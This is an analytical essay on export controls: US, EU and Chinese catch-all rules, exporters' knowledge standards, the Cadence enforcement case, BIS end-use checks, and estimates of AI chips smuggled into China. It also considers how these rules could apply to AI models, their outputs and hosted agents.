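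Section 744.6 controls what US persons do, even when no US item is involved. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars them from "support" for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons in the places the rule covers, or for certain foreign military intelligence services, without a licence. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the country. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the forbidden use. An American engineer in Singapore who repairs a Japanese pump for a foreign missile factory could break this rule without exporting anything. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) carries out a 2018 statute by controlling support for military intelligence.

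### The EU rules

The EU's catch-all controls are narrower. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) covers unlisted dual-use items for three kinds of use:

- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can deliver them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military items that someone exported from the EU without the necessary authorisation.

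The EU and US rules also differ in what triggers the licence requirement. An EU exporter needs an authorisation if the authority informs it that the items are or may be intended for one of these uses. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. EU member states can also extend their national rules to exporters who only have grounds to suspect such a use. Under the US rules, the exporter's knowledge triggers the licence requirement directly.

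Article 5 is structured similarly but covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The European Commission began seeking broader human rights controls in 2016, but Wolf and colleagues report that member states could agree only on a much reduced version focused on cyber-surveillance. The law firm Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* quotes the definition, which requires that the item be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". End use therefore matters under Article 5 only if the item was designed for that purpose. The article might cover spyware that no list mentions, but probably not a general office agent that a police force uses to search dissidents' mail.

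Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights. Member states usually do this by adopting a national list, as the Netherlands did for advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. Article 10 lets other member states rely on that list. If the authority in one of those states informs an exporter that an item on the Dutch list may be intended for a use of concern, the exporter needs an authorisation even if that state has never listed the item.

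Article 9 covers only dual-use items, so it is narrower than it sounds. Wolf and colleagues argue that an item with no connection to weapons or conventional military items can't meet the EU's definition of dual-use, whereas the US can also control purely civilian items. They conclude that member states would have to interpret "public security" much more broadly than before to use Article 9 for economic or strategic aims.

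### Notices, licences and end-user statements

Authorities often know more than exporters, for example from intelligence about a buyer. An is-informed notice lets them act on this knowledge without waiting for the exporter to discover it. Under the US nuclear rule, BIS can use such a notice to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in a forbidden use, without having to establish that it will. A senior BIS official must give or authorise the notice, and if it is oral, BIS must confirm it in writing within two working days. An exporter who has received no notice must still comply with the general rule.

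BIS can also inform everyone at once by publishing a rule. According to CSET, BIS did this in October 2022 to restrict US persons' support for advanced chipmaking in China. One part of the current rule requires a licence for certain chipmaking machines "regardless of end use or end user". BIS based this part on its end-use power over support for weapons, but it works almost like a list, because the exporter only has to check the machine and the destination.

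A licence is the government's permission for an export and can carry conditions. Wolf and colleagues object to media reports that call licences "waivers", because an exporter who applies for a licence is complying with the law. An export that meets the conditions of an exception needs no individual licence, but no exceptions apply to the US missile, chemical and biological catch-alls.

Authorities and exporters also rely on end-user statements, in which the buyer identifies the final user, describes the intended use and typically promises not to divert the item. In the EU, authorisation for a single export normally requires one. The AI Act also relies on a declaration, but from the provider rather than the buyer. The buyer is better placed to know the real use but may also have more reason to lie about it.

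### One pump order from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio makes a small stainless-steel pump for dairies. A trading company abroad orders six and says they are for water treatment. The buyer's country isn't under a US embargo, but it isn't exempt from the nuclear rule either.

The manufacturer first checks the list. Ordinary stainless steel is not one of the materials in the entry for chemical pumps, and no other entry fits. The manufacturer then checks the US lists of restricted parties and finds no match. At this point it has no reason to apply for a licence.

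But a trading company usually buys goods for someone else, so the manufacturer asks who will use the pumps. The trading company sends an end-user statement from a local chemical works, repeating that the pumps are for water treatment. To help the manufacturer supply the right pipe fittings, the trading company also attaches a drawing, which shows the cooling system of a heavy-water plant with the six pumps marked.

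The manufacturer now knows that the pumps will be used to produce heavy water, a material for certain nuclear reactors. The pumps will only circulate cooling water, but section 744.2 covers indirect use. It also applies whether or not international inspectors visit the plant. The manufacturer has to stop the shipment and apply for a licence, although it could send the same pumps to a cheese factory in the same town without one.

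BIS then considers the factors in section 744.2:

- whether the pumps suit the stated use, and whether that use suits the end user
- how important the pumps are for nuclear purposes
- whether the end user has bought goods secretly or illegally, or has diverted earlier shipments
- what assurances it has given against use in nuclear explosives
- whether the country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts inspections and has adequate export controls of its own.

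The rule doesn't assign fixed weights to these factors. If the plant is a well-documented civilian facility and the chemical works corrects its statement, BIS might grant a licence on condition that the pumps stay there. If the chemical works tried to hide the plant and intelligence suggests a weapons programme, BIS will probably refuse. The pumps' ordinary quality counts in the buyer's favour under the second factor, but the export still needs a licence.

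Suppose instead that the trading company never sends the drawing. The manufacturer has a plausible statement and no evidence against it, so it prepares to ship the pumps. BIS, however, has intelligence that this trading company supplies the heavy-water plant. It can tell the manufacturer by telephone that these exports need a licence, then confirm this in writing. The manufacturer must then apply for one, even if it still believes the pumps are for water treatment.

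A German manufacturer, by contrast, would have to notify the German authority if it saw the drawing and was aware of a link to nuclear weapons. The authority would then decide whether to require a licence. If the heavy-water plant served only civilian purposes, Article 4 wouldn't apply, although a national rule might.

### Export controls on AI itself

A general language model resembles the dairy pump more than the listed chemical pump. SIPRI explains that export controls can treat an AI model as software or as technology. Lists describe some software directly. Other software is generally controlled if its developer specially designed or modified it for a controlled item, and technology is generally controlled if it is required for that item's controlled performance. A model trained to steer a particular missile could meet these tests, but one that drafts email and could also explain some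 missile engineering probably wouldn't. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt from list controls, and this exemption covers many open models.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list based on their capability. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The catch-all controls on weapons already apply to models. In CSET's example, a foreign company plans to pass a US-origin model to another foreign organisation, and BIS believes the recipient could use it to develop a missile. BIS can tell the company that it needs a licence, even though the model is on no list. A US person who uses any model, including a foreign or open-source one, to help develop a biological weapon breaks section 744.6. But these controls don't cover a foreign person abroad who uses a foreign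 model with no US connection, or work done entirely within the United States that involves no foreigners.

BIS applied the same approach to computing in a policy statement of 13 May 2025. It warned that exporters may need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that the recipient, such as a cloud company, will use them to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a party headquartered in China or another listed country. If a cloud company begins to use chips it already has for such training, the change may count as a transfer within the country that needs a licence. US persons who support the training may also need one. The statement explained how BIS applies its existing rules on weapons, military intelligence and US persons.

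An AI model can also produce controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can be subject to export controls, because the rules define technology by its content and not by who or what produced it. If a US model gives a user in another country an accurate design for a controlled radar component, the answer could be an illegal export. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four US developers ordinary questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Each produced information in at least one category that an expert thought US arms export rules would probably control. The Institute did not check the answers by building anything from them.

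The legal argument is stronger on whether export controls can cover a model's answers than on who exports them. Just Security argues that the exporter is the company that developed the model and offers it to users, because that company can screen users and restrict answers. But the EAR defines an exporter as someone who determines and controls what leaves the country, and a company doesn't choose each answer or know in advance what it will contain. The exclusion for published information adds another difficulty, because repeating a public textbook exports nothing controlled, but combining scattered facts into a new design might. The company would have to classify each answer while the model was writing it, often without reliable information about the user's nationality or location.

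The EAR and the arms export rules are in force, but their application to model outputs is unsettled, and according to the article, neither responsible US agency has issued authoritative guidance. A catch-all control could cover an answer that matches no list entry, but it would not entirely avoid the problem of classification, because the company would have to know, or learn from BIS, that the user wanted the answer for a forbidden purpose.

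Governments can also restrict access to a model whatever its use. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June 2026 that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5. Such a control depends on the model and the user's nationality, so it applies whether a foreigner wants to attack a power grid or fix a spreadsheet.

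### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. The catalogue has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a longer part for technologies whose export is restricted (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025).

The draft uses several kinds of criteria. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could restrict the export of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a technical threshold of the kind found in most control lists. The draft also uses training data as a criterion, and would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), an explanation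 of the draft by China's state news agency, also lists a prohibition on technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and a restriction on technology that helps find software vulnerabilities.

For agents, the draft refers to use. Chan describes a ban on exporting agents "designed to be used" in highly sensitive environments such as national defence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) instead describes agents that "serve" defence, critical information infrastructure and core government affairs. The difference would matter for a general office agent that a defence ministry starts using after its release, because the agent would serve defence without having been designed for it. If the final text follows Chan's wording, the ban will depend on a purpose fixed in advance, much as the AI Act does.

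An analyst quoted by Global Times says the draft integrates regulation with end use, but in her example, core models are prohibited and important ones only restricted. That distinguishes between technologies regardless of what a foreign buyer would do with them.

The method of access matters more. According to Xie and Huang, the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count, but letting the customer use it through a website, app or programming interface would not, whatever the customer asked it to do. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could allow Chinese developers to keep expanding internationally while giving Beijing more oversight of sensitive transfers. But a foreign customer's hosted agent could also change its function without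 triggering the draft's controls.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and China appears not to have adopted the new catalogue by early December 2026. A temporary registration duty has applied since 16 October. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, and to state the recipient, the destination and what the technology is for.

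## What must an exporter know before a catch-all control applies?

China's temporary registration duty applies whether or not an exporter suspects anything, but EU and US catch-all controls usually depend on what the exporter knows. The required state of mind is called the knowledge standard. A manufacturer that has seen its own pumps marked on a drawing of a weapons plant meets any such standard. Most orders are harder to judge, because the buyer may be vague about where the pumps are going, or a salesperson may have noticed something odd and told nobody.

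### Five standards

Four of the standards below come from the European Union's dual-use regulation. The US standard comes from the definition of knowledge in section 772.1 of the EAR.

| Standard | Legal text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the authority | Items "are or may be intended" for a forbidden use (EU, Articles 4(1) and 5(1)) | The exporter needs an authorisation, whatever it knew before |
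| Actual awareness | The exporter "is aware" that items "are intended" for such a use (EU, Article 4(2)) | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides |
| Awareness of a high probability | "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence" (US, section 772.1) | The exporter needs a licence |
| Grounds for suspicion | "grounds for suspecting" that items "are or may be intended" for such a use (EU, Article 4(3)) | The exporter needs an authorisation, if its member state has adopted this rule |
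| Awareness through due diligence | The exporter is aware "according to its due diligence findings" (EU, Article 5(2), cyber-surveillance items only) | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides |

Suppose a manufacturer receives an order for six pumps that might be for a nuclear weapons programme, a use that both EU and US law cover. If it has the drawing, it is actually aware of the use. If it doesn't have the drawing, but the buyer wants the pumps delivered to the gate of a military nuclear site and won't name the user, a US exporter would struggle to deny that it was aware of a high probability of that use. If the manufacturer knows only that the buyer started trading last month and doesn't want the pumps installed, it may have only grounds for suspicion. It would then need an authorisation in a member state that has adopted the suspicion rule, but in other member states it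 could ship the pumps unless the authority had sent it a notice.

The US definition also covers positive knowledge and substantial certainty. Awareness of a high probability can be inferred from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. An exporter who doesn't look at the drawing for fear of what it might show can therefore still be found to have known. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the "high probability" standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and in US foreign anti-bribery law since 1988. In bribery cases, it helps prosecutors reach companies that pay through a middleman.

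The EU's word "aware" is narrower. In the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), it means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and a mere possibility of misuse isn't enough. The guidelines mainly concern surveillance technology, but they treat "aware" as an existing concept that Article 4 also uses. Under the guidelines, an exporter must still take steps to learn enough about the risks.

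These two statements are hard to reconcile, because an exporter who never asks has no positive knowledge, even if it had a duty to ask. That duty has a firmer basis in Article 5(2), which refers to due diligence findings, than in Article 4(2), which doesn't. SIPRI reports that the Commission issued the guidelines as a recommendation, so they don't bind a court that reads Article 4 more literally.

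### Red flags

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, known as the "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains how US exporters should act under the knowledge standard. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that an item may be going to a forbidden use, user or destination. Examples include:

- a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers
- a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance
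- an order for 120-volt equipment from a country that uses 220 volts
- a freight forwarding company named as the final destination.

Without a red flag, an exporter generally has no duty to investigate. It can rely on what the customer says and repeat it in its export documents. Once a red flag appears in information that reaches the firm, the exporter must ask about the end use, end user and destination, then reassess everything it knows. The sale can go ahead if the red flag has a good explanation. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. An exporter that ships anyway risks being found to have had knowledge.

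A red flag is therefore not knowledge in itself, because it may have an innocent explanation, such as the bakery also doing engraving. But ignoring a red flag is evidence of conscious disregard, from which knowledge can be inferred.

Since the duty to ask depends on what information reaches the firm, a firm might try to avoid receiving any. BIS calls this self-blinding. Its example is a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the real end use. This doesn't protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. BIS also warns that a firm can be liable for what one employee knows, so the firm needs a procedure for getting such information to senior staff. But its guidance doesn't change the EAR, and Export Law Blog points out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations specifies when a company, rather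 than a person, knows something.

### Needing a licence and being at fault

In the main US catch-all controls, knowledge triggers the licence requirement, so an exporter who lacks that knowledge may have done nothing wrong. A pump maker whose pumps end up in a missile commits no violation by shipping them if it has received no notice and doesn't know, in the section 772.1 sense, that they are going to a missile plant. The rules on named end users are stricter. An exporter needs a licence to supply a company on the US Entity List even if it hasn't noticed that the company is listed.

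BIS doesn't have to prove knowledge to impose civil penalties for breaking the Entity List rules. It can also bring a separate civil charge of acting with knowledge of a violation, which uses the definition of knowledge in section 772.1. Prosecutors have to prove more for a criminal conviction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence Design Systems lists four elements of the underlying offence: the defendant exported an item, or caused or helped the export; the item needed a licence; the defendant didn't get one; and the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully".

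### What Cadence's staff knew

Cadence is a Californian company that makes chip-design hardware and software. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to settle a civil case with BIS. Both cases concerned sales to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for using US components in the Tianhe supercomputers, which BIS believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence therefore needed a licence because NUDT was on the list, not because of a catch-all control, but BIS used the same definition of knowledge that applies to catch-all controls.

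Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied NUDT through an account in the name of Central South CAD Center (CSCC). BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) records 56 sales and loans to CSCC between 2015 and 2020, worth about $45.3 million. The plea agreement also gives 56, but the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives at least 59.

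Most of the evidence about what staff knew came from emails and business records:

- On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff that sales to NUDT would need licences.
- In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".
- In 2016 the subsidiary wrote training invitations for people from CSCC that referred to them as NUDT staff.
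- In 2017 a sales representative's expense report named the same customer as Central South CAD Center and, twice, as NUDT.
- Technicians installed Cadence's hardware on NUDT's campus. One of them called it a "military based campus".
- In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email and send it again without a reference to the Chinese army.

Managers outside China also had some of the facts. In June 2017 the vice-president for the Asia-Pacific region told a more senior executive that CSCC was the design arm of the organisation that made Tianhe. The executive replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." In April 2020 a credit manager warned the finance department that "there is literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. The finance vice-president treated this as a question of whether CSCC would pay.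 Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC.

In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no forbidden user was involved. Such a letter is weak evidence when the supplier's own files contradict it, so under the guidance, exporters should review all the information again after they inquire.

Until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer, and some sales staff hid CSCC's connection to NUDT from compliance staff. Commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of one of these salespeople's pay in 2020. In mid-2020 a change in the US rule on military end users prompted Cadence to review its Chinese customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, compliance staff found no public record that CSCC existed, but in Cadence's own records they found NUDT email addresses and installations on NUDT's campus. Cadence dropped CSCC that September,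 more than a year before BIS sent its is-informed notice about CSCC in November 2021.

Cadence then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with close links to both CSCC and NUDT. Cadence checked that Phytium was a legally separate company and obtained a signed assurance about military use. But Cadence now knew that the earlier exports had been illegal, and an employee wrote that CSCC and Phytium were "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and designs until February 2021 and stopped dealing with Phytium in March, shortly before BIS added Phytium to the Entity List too.

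The two settlements describe Cadence's state of mind differently. In the criminal case, Cadence admitted that it knew CSCC was an alias for NUDT, knew that unlicensed exports were unlawful, and exported willfully. In the civil case, BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know this, or was at least aware of circumstances that "should have prompted further due diligence". Awareness of such circumstances seems a weaker standard than "high probability", since a circumstance can call for more checks long before it makes a violation likely.

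Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*, a law firm's commentary, presents the outcome as liability without proof of actual knowledge. It describes the action as a direct answer to members of Congress who complained in late 2024 that BIS wasn't using its full definition of knowledge. The case is weak authority for a low threshold, though, because Cadence settled, so no judge ruled on the phrase, and there was strong evidence that some of its staff actually knew. The settlement also didn't resolve when a company counts as knowing something that its compliance department doesn't, because Cadence accepted responsibility for everything its employees did.

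Cadence agreed to pay about $117.8 million in the criminal case and $95.3 million in the civil one. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total was about $140.6 million.

### Knowledge and foreseeability

Under a catch-all control, the exporter's knowledge concerns a particular transaction. Under the AI Act, a provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse before it has any particular customer in mind. That test depends on what could be expected, not on what the provider knew, so a misuse can count even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

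A provider can therefore foresee a misuse without knowing that any given customer is responsible for it. Suppose 1% of firms that buy an office agent use it to rank job applicants against the provider's instructions, and the provider has 1,000 customers. It should expect about ten of them to do this. If the firms act independently, the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 23,000, so the misuse is almost certain to happen. But the probability for any one firm is still 1%, which is not high. Under a knowledge standard, the provider would have no duty towards that firm until it learned something more specific.

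A provider can also know about a use that it could hardly have foreseen, for example when a customer writes to the support desk that it has connected its scheduling agent to a crop-spraying drone.

The AI Act covers common misuses earlier than a catch-all control does, but the legal effect is small because foreseeable misuse doesn't make an agent high-risk. A catch-all control applies later, once the exporter has the relevant knowledge, but it can have a larger effect because an export that previously needed no licence may then need one.

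In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of knowledge and replacing the words "high probability", which could have moved the US standard closer to foreseeability. An exporter might then have been liable for what a sensible person in its position would have realised. The definition BIS quoted against Cadence in 2025 still refers to a high probability and not to a reasonable person. But the charge that circumstances "should have prompted" further checks comes close to the test proposed in 2004.

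### What an agent's provider knows

Under section 744.6 of the EAR, whether a US company can legally provide a service can depend on what it knows about the service's use. Suppose a company hosts an office agent for a trading firm abroad, and the firm starts using it to find and order parts for a missile programme. The company may be breaking the law once it knows that the service may assist the programme, even if the service itself hasn't changed.

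If the provider stores every action, its logs contain the orders, perhaps among millions of entries no one has read. I don't think an unread log alone amounts to knowledge under section 772.1. The definition requires awareness, and conscious disregard requires facts "known to a person". GW Thompson Law raises a similar doubt about a case where BIS relied on an outside tip-off that the exporter may never have read. Wilful avoidance is also hard to establish, because a company with no red flags has no general duty to check what its customers tell it.

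The Cadence case gives only limited help, because BIS never had to argue that the company's databases alone gave it knowledge. NUDT's email addresses were in those databases for years before the compliance staff looked, but sales staff and technicians had known about the connection all along. In a part of the case closer to an automated service, three other companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, downloaded software from Cadence's website because of gaps in its systems for blocking them. BIS charged Cadence with three violations without alleging that it knew about the downloads. It didn't need to allege knowledge because the companies were on the list, but a provider's ignorance would matter if the customer were unlisted.

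The answer changes if software picks out the suspicious orders. The provider's filter might mark the trading firm's orders as possible missile parts and send an alert to a mailbox. If an employee opens the alert, the provider has a red flag and must inquire. If the company has decided that nobody will open the mailbox, BIS could reasonably call that self-blinding, even though no person knows about this particular customer. A provider with no filter would be in a safer position, so companies have a reason under this standard not to build one. False alarms strengthen that reason, because each alert creates work and possible liability.

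BIS has faced a similar problem with banks, which process huge numbers of payments automatically and are barred from financing exports they know to be illegal. Davis Polk, a law firm, explains that BIS may find that a bank had knowledge if it went ahead with a transaction despite red flags. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, BIS recommends that banks check their customers, review transactions afterwards, and screen in real time only in limited circumstances. A provider could similarly check who its customers are and review samples of their agents' logs. These are best practices for banks, though, and BIS hasn't extended them to companies that host agents.

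Reading the log wouldn't always make an employee aware of how the agent is being used. An order for missile parts may be recognisable, as is the manager's request in case A to rank 40 applicants. In case C, no single entry records a decision to screen applicants, so an employee could read a week of that log without becoming aware that the agent is screening them.

Some providers promise by contract not to store what their customers' agents do, and law firms and hospitals have good reasons to ask for this. The guidance warns exporters not to cut off information that reaches them "in the normal course of business". A provider that has never kept logs isn't doing that, but one that stopped keeping them after a lawyer warned that they might reveal a weapons customer would be, even if the two providers' contracts were identical. Both would still have to act on what they learned from sales calls,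 invoices and support requests.

A provider knows least when the model runs on the customer's own machines, because it may learn nothing after delivery until the customer asks for help. One red flag in the guidance covers this situation for physical goods, in which a supplier receives a request to service or upgrade an item that a third party has altered for a more advanced use, one that would normally need a licence. The supplier must resolve the red flag before it does the work. If the trading firm asked the provider to make its agent better at comparing rocket nozzles, the request would be a red flag, but a firm with capable engineers might never need to ask.

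## How well are end-use controls enforced?

After a pump or a server leaves the factory, its maker may hear nothing more about it, and the licensing authority has only the export papers. Somebody usually has to visit the foreign buyer to find out how the item is used. BIS, the US export control agency, calls these visits end-use checks. Before shipment or after delivery, an official checks whether the buyer is genuine, whether the item is there and whether the buyer is using it as declared.

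### Checks, officers and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), so each would have made about 135 checks, or roughly one every two working days, in addition to travelling. A single officer covered South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, which calls for more funding.

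BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The US exports roughly $2 trillion of goods a year, so the budget is about 12 cents for every $1,000 of exports, and it also covers licensing and investigations that lead to tariffs. BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Another Mondaq article reports that the request would raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. More money may not be enough, because GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and its funded posts rose from 403 to 585, but still recommended long-term workforce planning.

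BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The Cadence settlement accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Without it, civil penalties would have risen from $10 million to about $13 million. The 65 convictions BIS reports for fiscal 2025 are also a poor measure of end-use enforcement, because they include people who smuggled guns to Mexico and a man who conspired to distribute heroin and fentanyl.

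In the EU, member states enforce the rules, and Article 26 of the dual-use regulation requires the Commission to report each year on authorisations, denials and penalties. Authorisation and denial figures are weak evidence of how well catch-all controls are enforced in the EU or the US, because they cover only exporters who applied for a licence. If a manufacturer ignores a red flag and ships an unlisted pump without applying, the export doesn't appear in either figure.

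### What auditors found in the Russian checks

Investigators in Ukraine have found Western electronics in the remains of Russian missiles and drones. A recovered chip proves that a control failed only if someone can show the chip was exported after the control took effect. Russia may have bought it before February 2022, when the US imposed strict controls on many items that had previously needed no licence. But Russia kept looking for these parts. In July 2023 BIS and its allies named 38 items Russia was seeking for its weapons programmes, and by February 2024 the list had grown to 50.

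The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS used end-use checks to stop such goods from reaching Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of the 676 relevant checks favourable. It rated 38 unfavourable because of signs of diversion or another violation, and 94 unverified, for instance because the officer could not get into the building or find the company.

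BIS tries to choose suspicious shipments, so these ratings don't imply a diversion rate of 6%. It also checks less than 1% of exported items each year. So small a sample can work well if BIS picks the right shipments, but the auditors found little reason for confidence in how it picked them. Most of the specialists they interviewed didn't mention using the main targeting guidelines, and one had never heard of them. One specialist searched the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back five years. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

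The follow-up was weak too. BIS rules require an investigative lead after every unfavourable check, but specialists had opened none for 7 of the 38. They had also left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off an internal watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. One officer reported that a company had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going, and recommended adding it to the public list of unverified buyers. Nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

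This is partly because the work grew so quickly after the invasion. But in 2020 auditors had already criticised the selection of checks, and the guides BIS wrote in response explained only how to enter data. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

The auditors also planned to assess how BIS punishes violators, but didn't because too few cases had ended. BIS had opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus and closed seven. A case generally takes four or five years, and the goods may be gone by then.

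### How diversion works

Diversion is the passing of an item to an end use or end user other than the one declared. The most detailed recent account is in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises an indictment from March 2026. BIS identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro, a US company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. Prosecutors have not yet proved these allegations. They describe the following steps:

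1. A company in South-East Asia ordered servers from the manufacturer, supposedly for its own use. The defendants, who included a co-founder of the manufacturer, helped to prepare false documents naming it as the end user.
2. The manufacturer shipped the servers through Taiwan to the buyer, a route that attracted less suspicion than a direct sale to China.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.
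4. The defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for inspectors to find.

The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth went to China over about three weeks in spring 2025. The replicas were first meant for the manufacturer's own auditors. Later, before a Commerce Department visit, security cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas.

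An end-use check is therefore limited by the inspector's ability to recognise the item. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) identifies the buyer, from press reports, as a Bangkok firm. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred. An officer who counted boxes in that warehouse might have rated the buyer favourable, but the buyer might have found it harder to explain how it would power the servers.

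Diversion can happen without a second shipment. A company can buy a machine for civilian work, use it that way for three years and then accept a military order. Most BIS checks happen after delivery, but a visit in the first year can't detect a use that begins in the fourth. The owner of chips in a data centre can change their use even more easily, by renting them to a different customer.

### How many chips have reached China?

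The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have tried to estimate how many arrived anyway, though most smuggling leaves no public record.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and the median is about a third of all China's AI computing power.

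Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first adds up allegations from indictments and the press, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounts the total for error and scales it up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells. Their medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

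The first calculation depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. There isn't enough evidence to tell which end of that range is closer to the true rate. At 80%, 100,000 chips in known cases would imply 125,000 in total, while at 10% they would imply a million.

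Another analyst, writing for ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are similar but not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's grey-market calculation follows the CNAS method. Customs data offer more independent evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules on a product's origin, but this gap is large and smugglers want the product.

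These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that was generally legal until November 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US officials suspect it also sent some to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The public evidence still doesn't establish whether a third of the chips went missing, even though this case involves only one customer and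 a product that inspectors can physically count.

Megaspeed showed warning signs before it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites New York Times reporting that the company passed to a new Singaporean owner in November 2023, three weeks after the US had barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Four days after the change of owner, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

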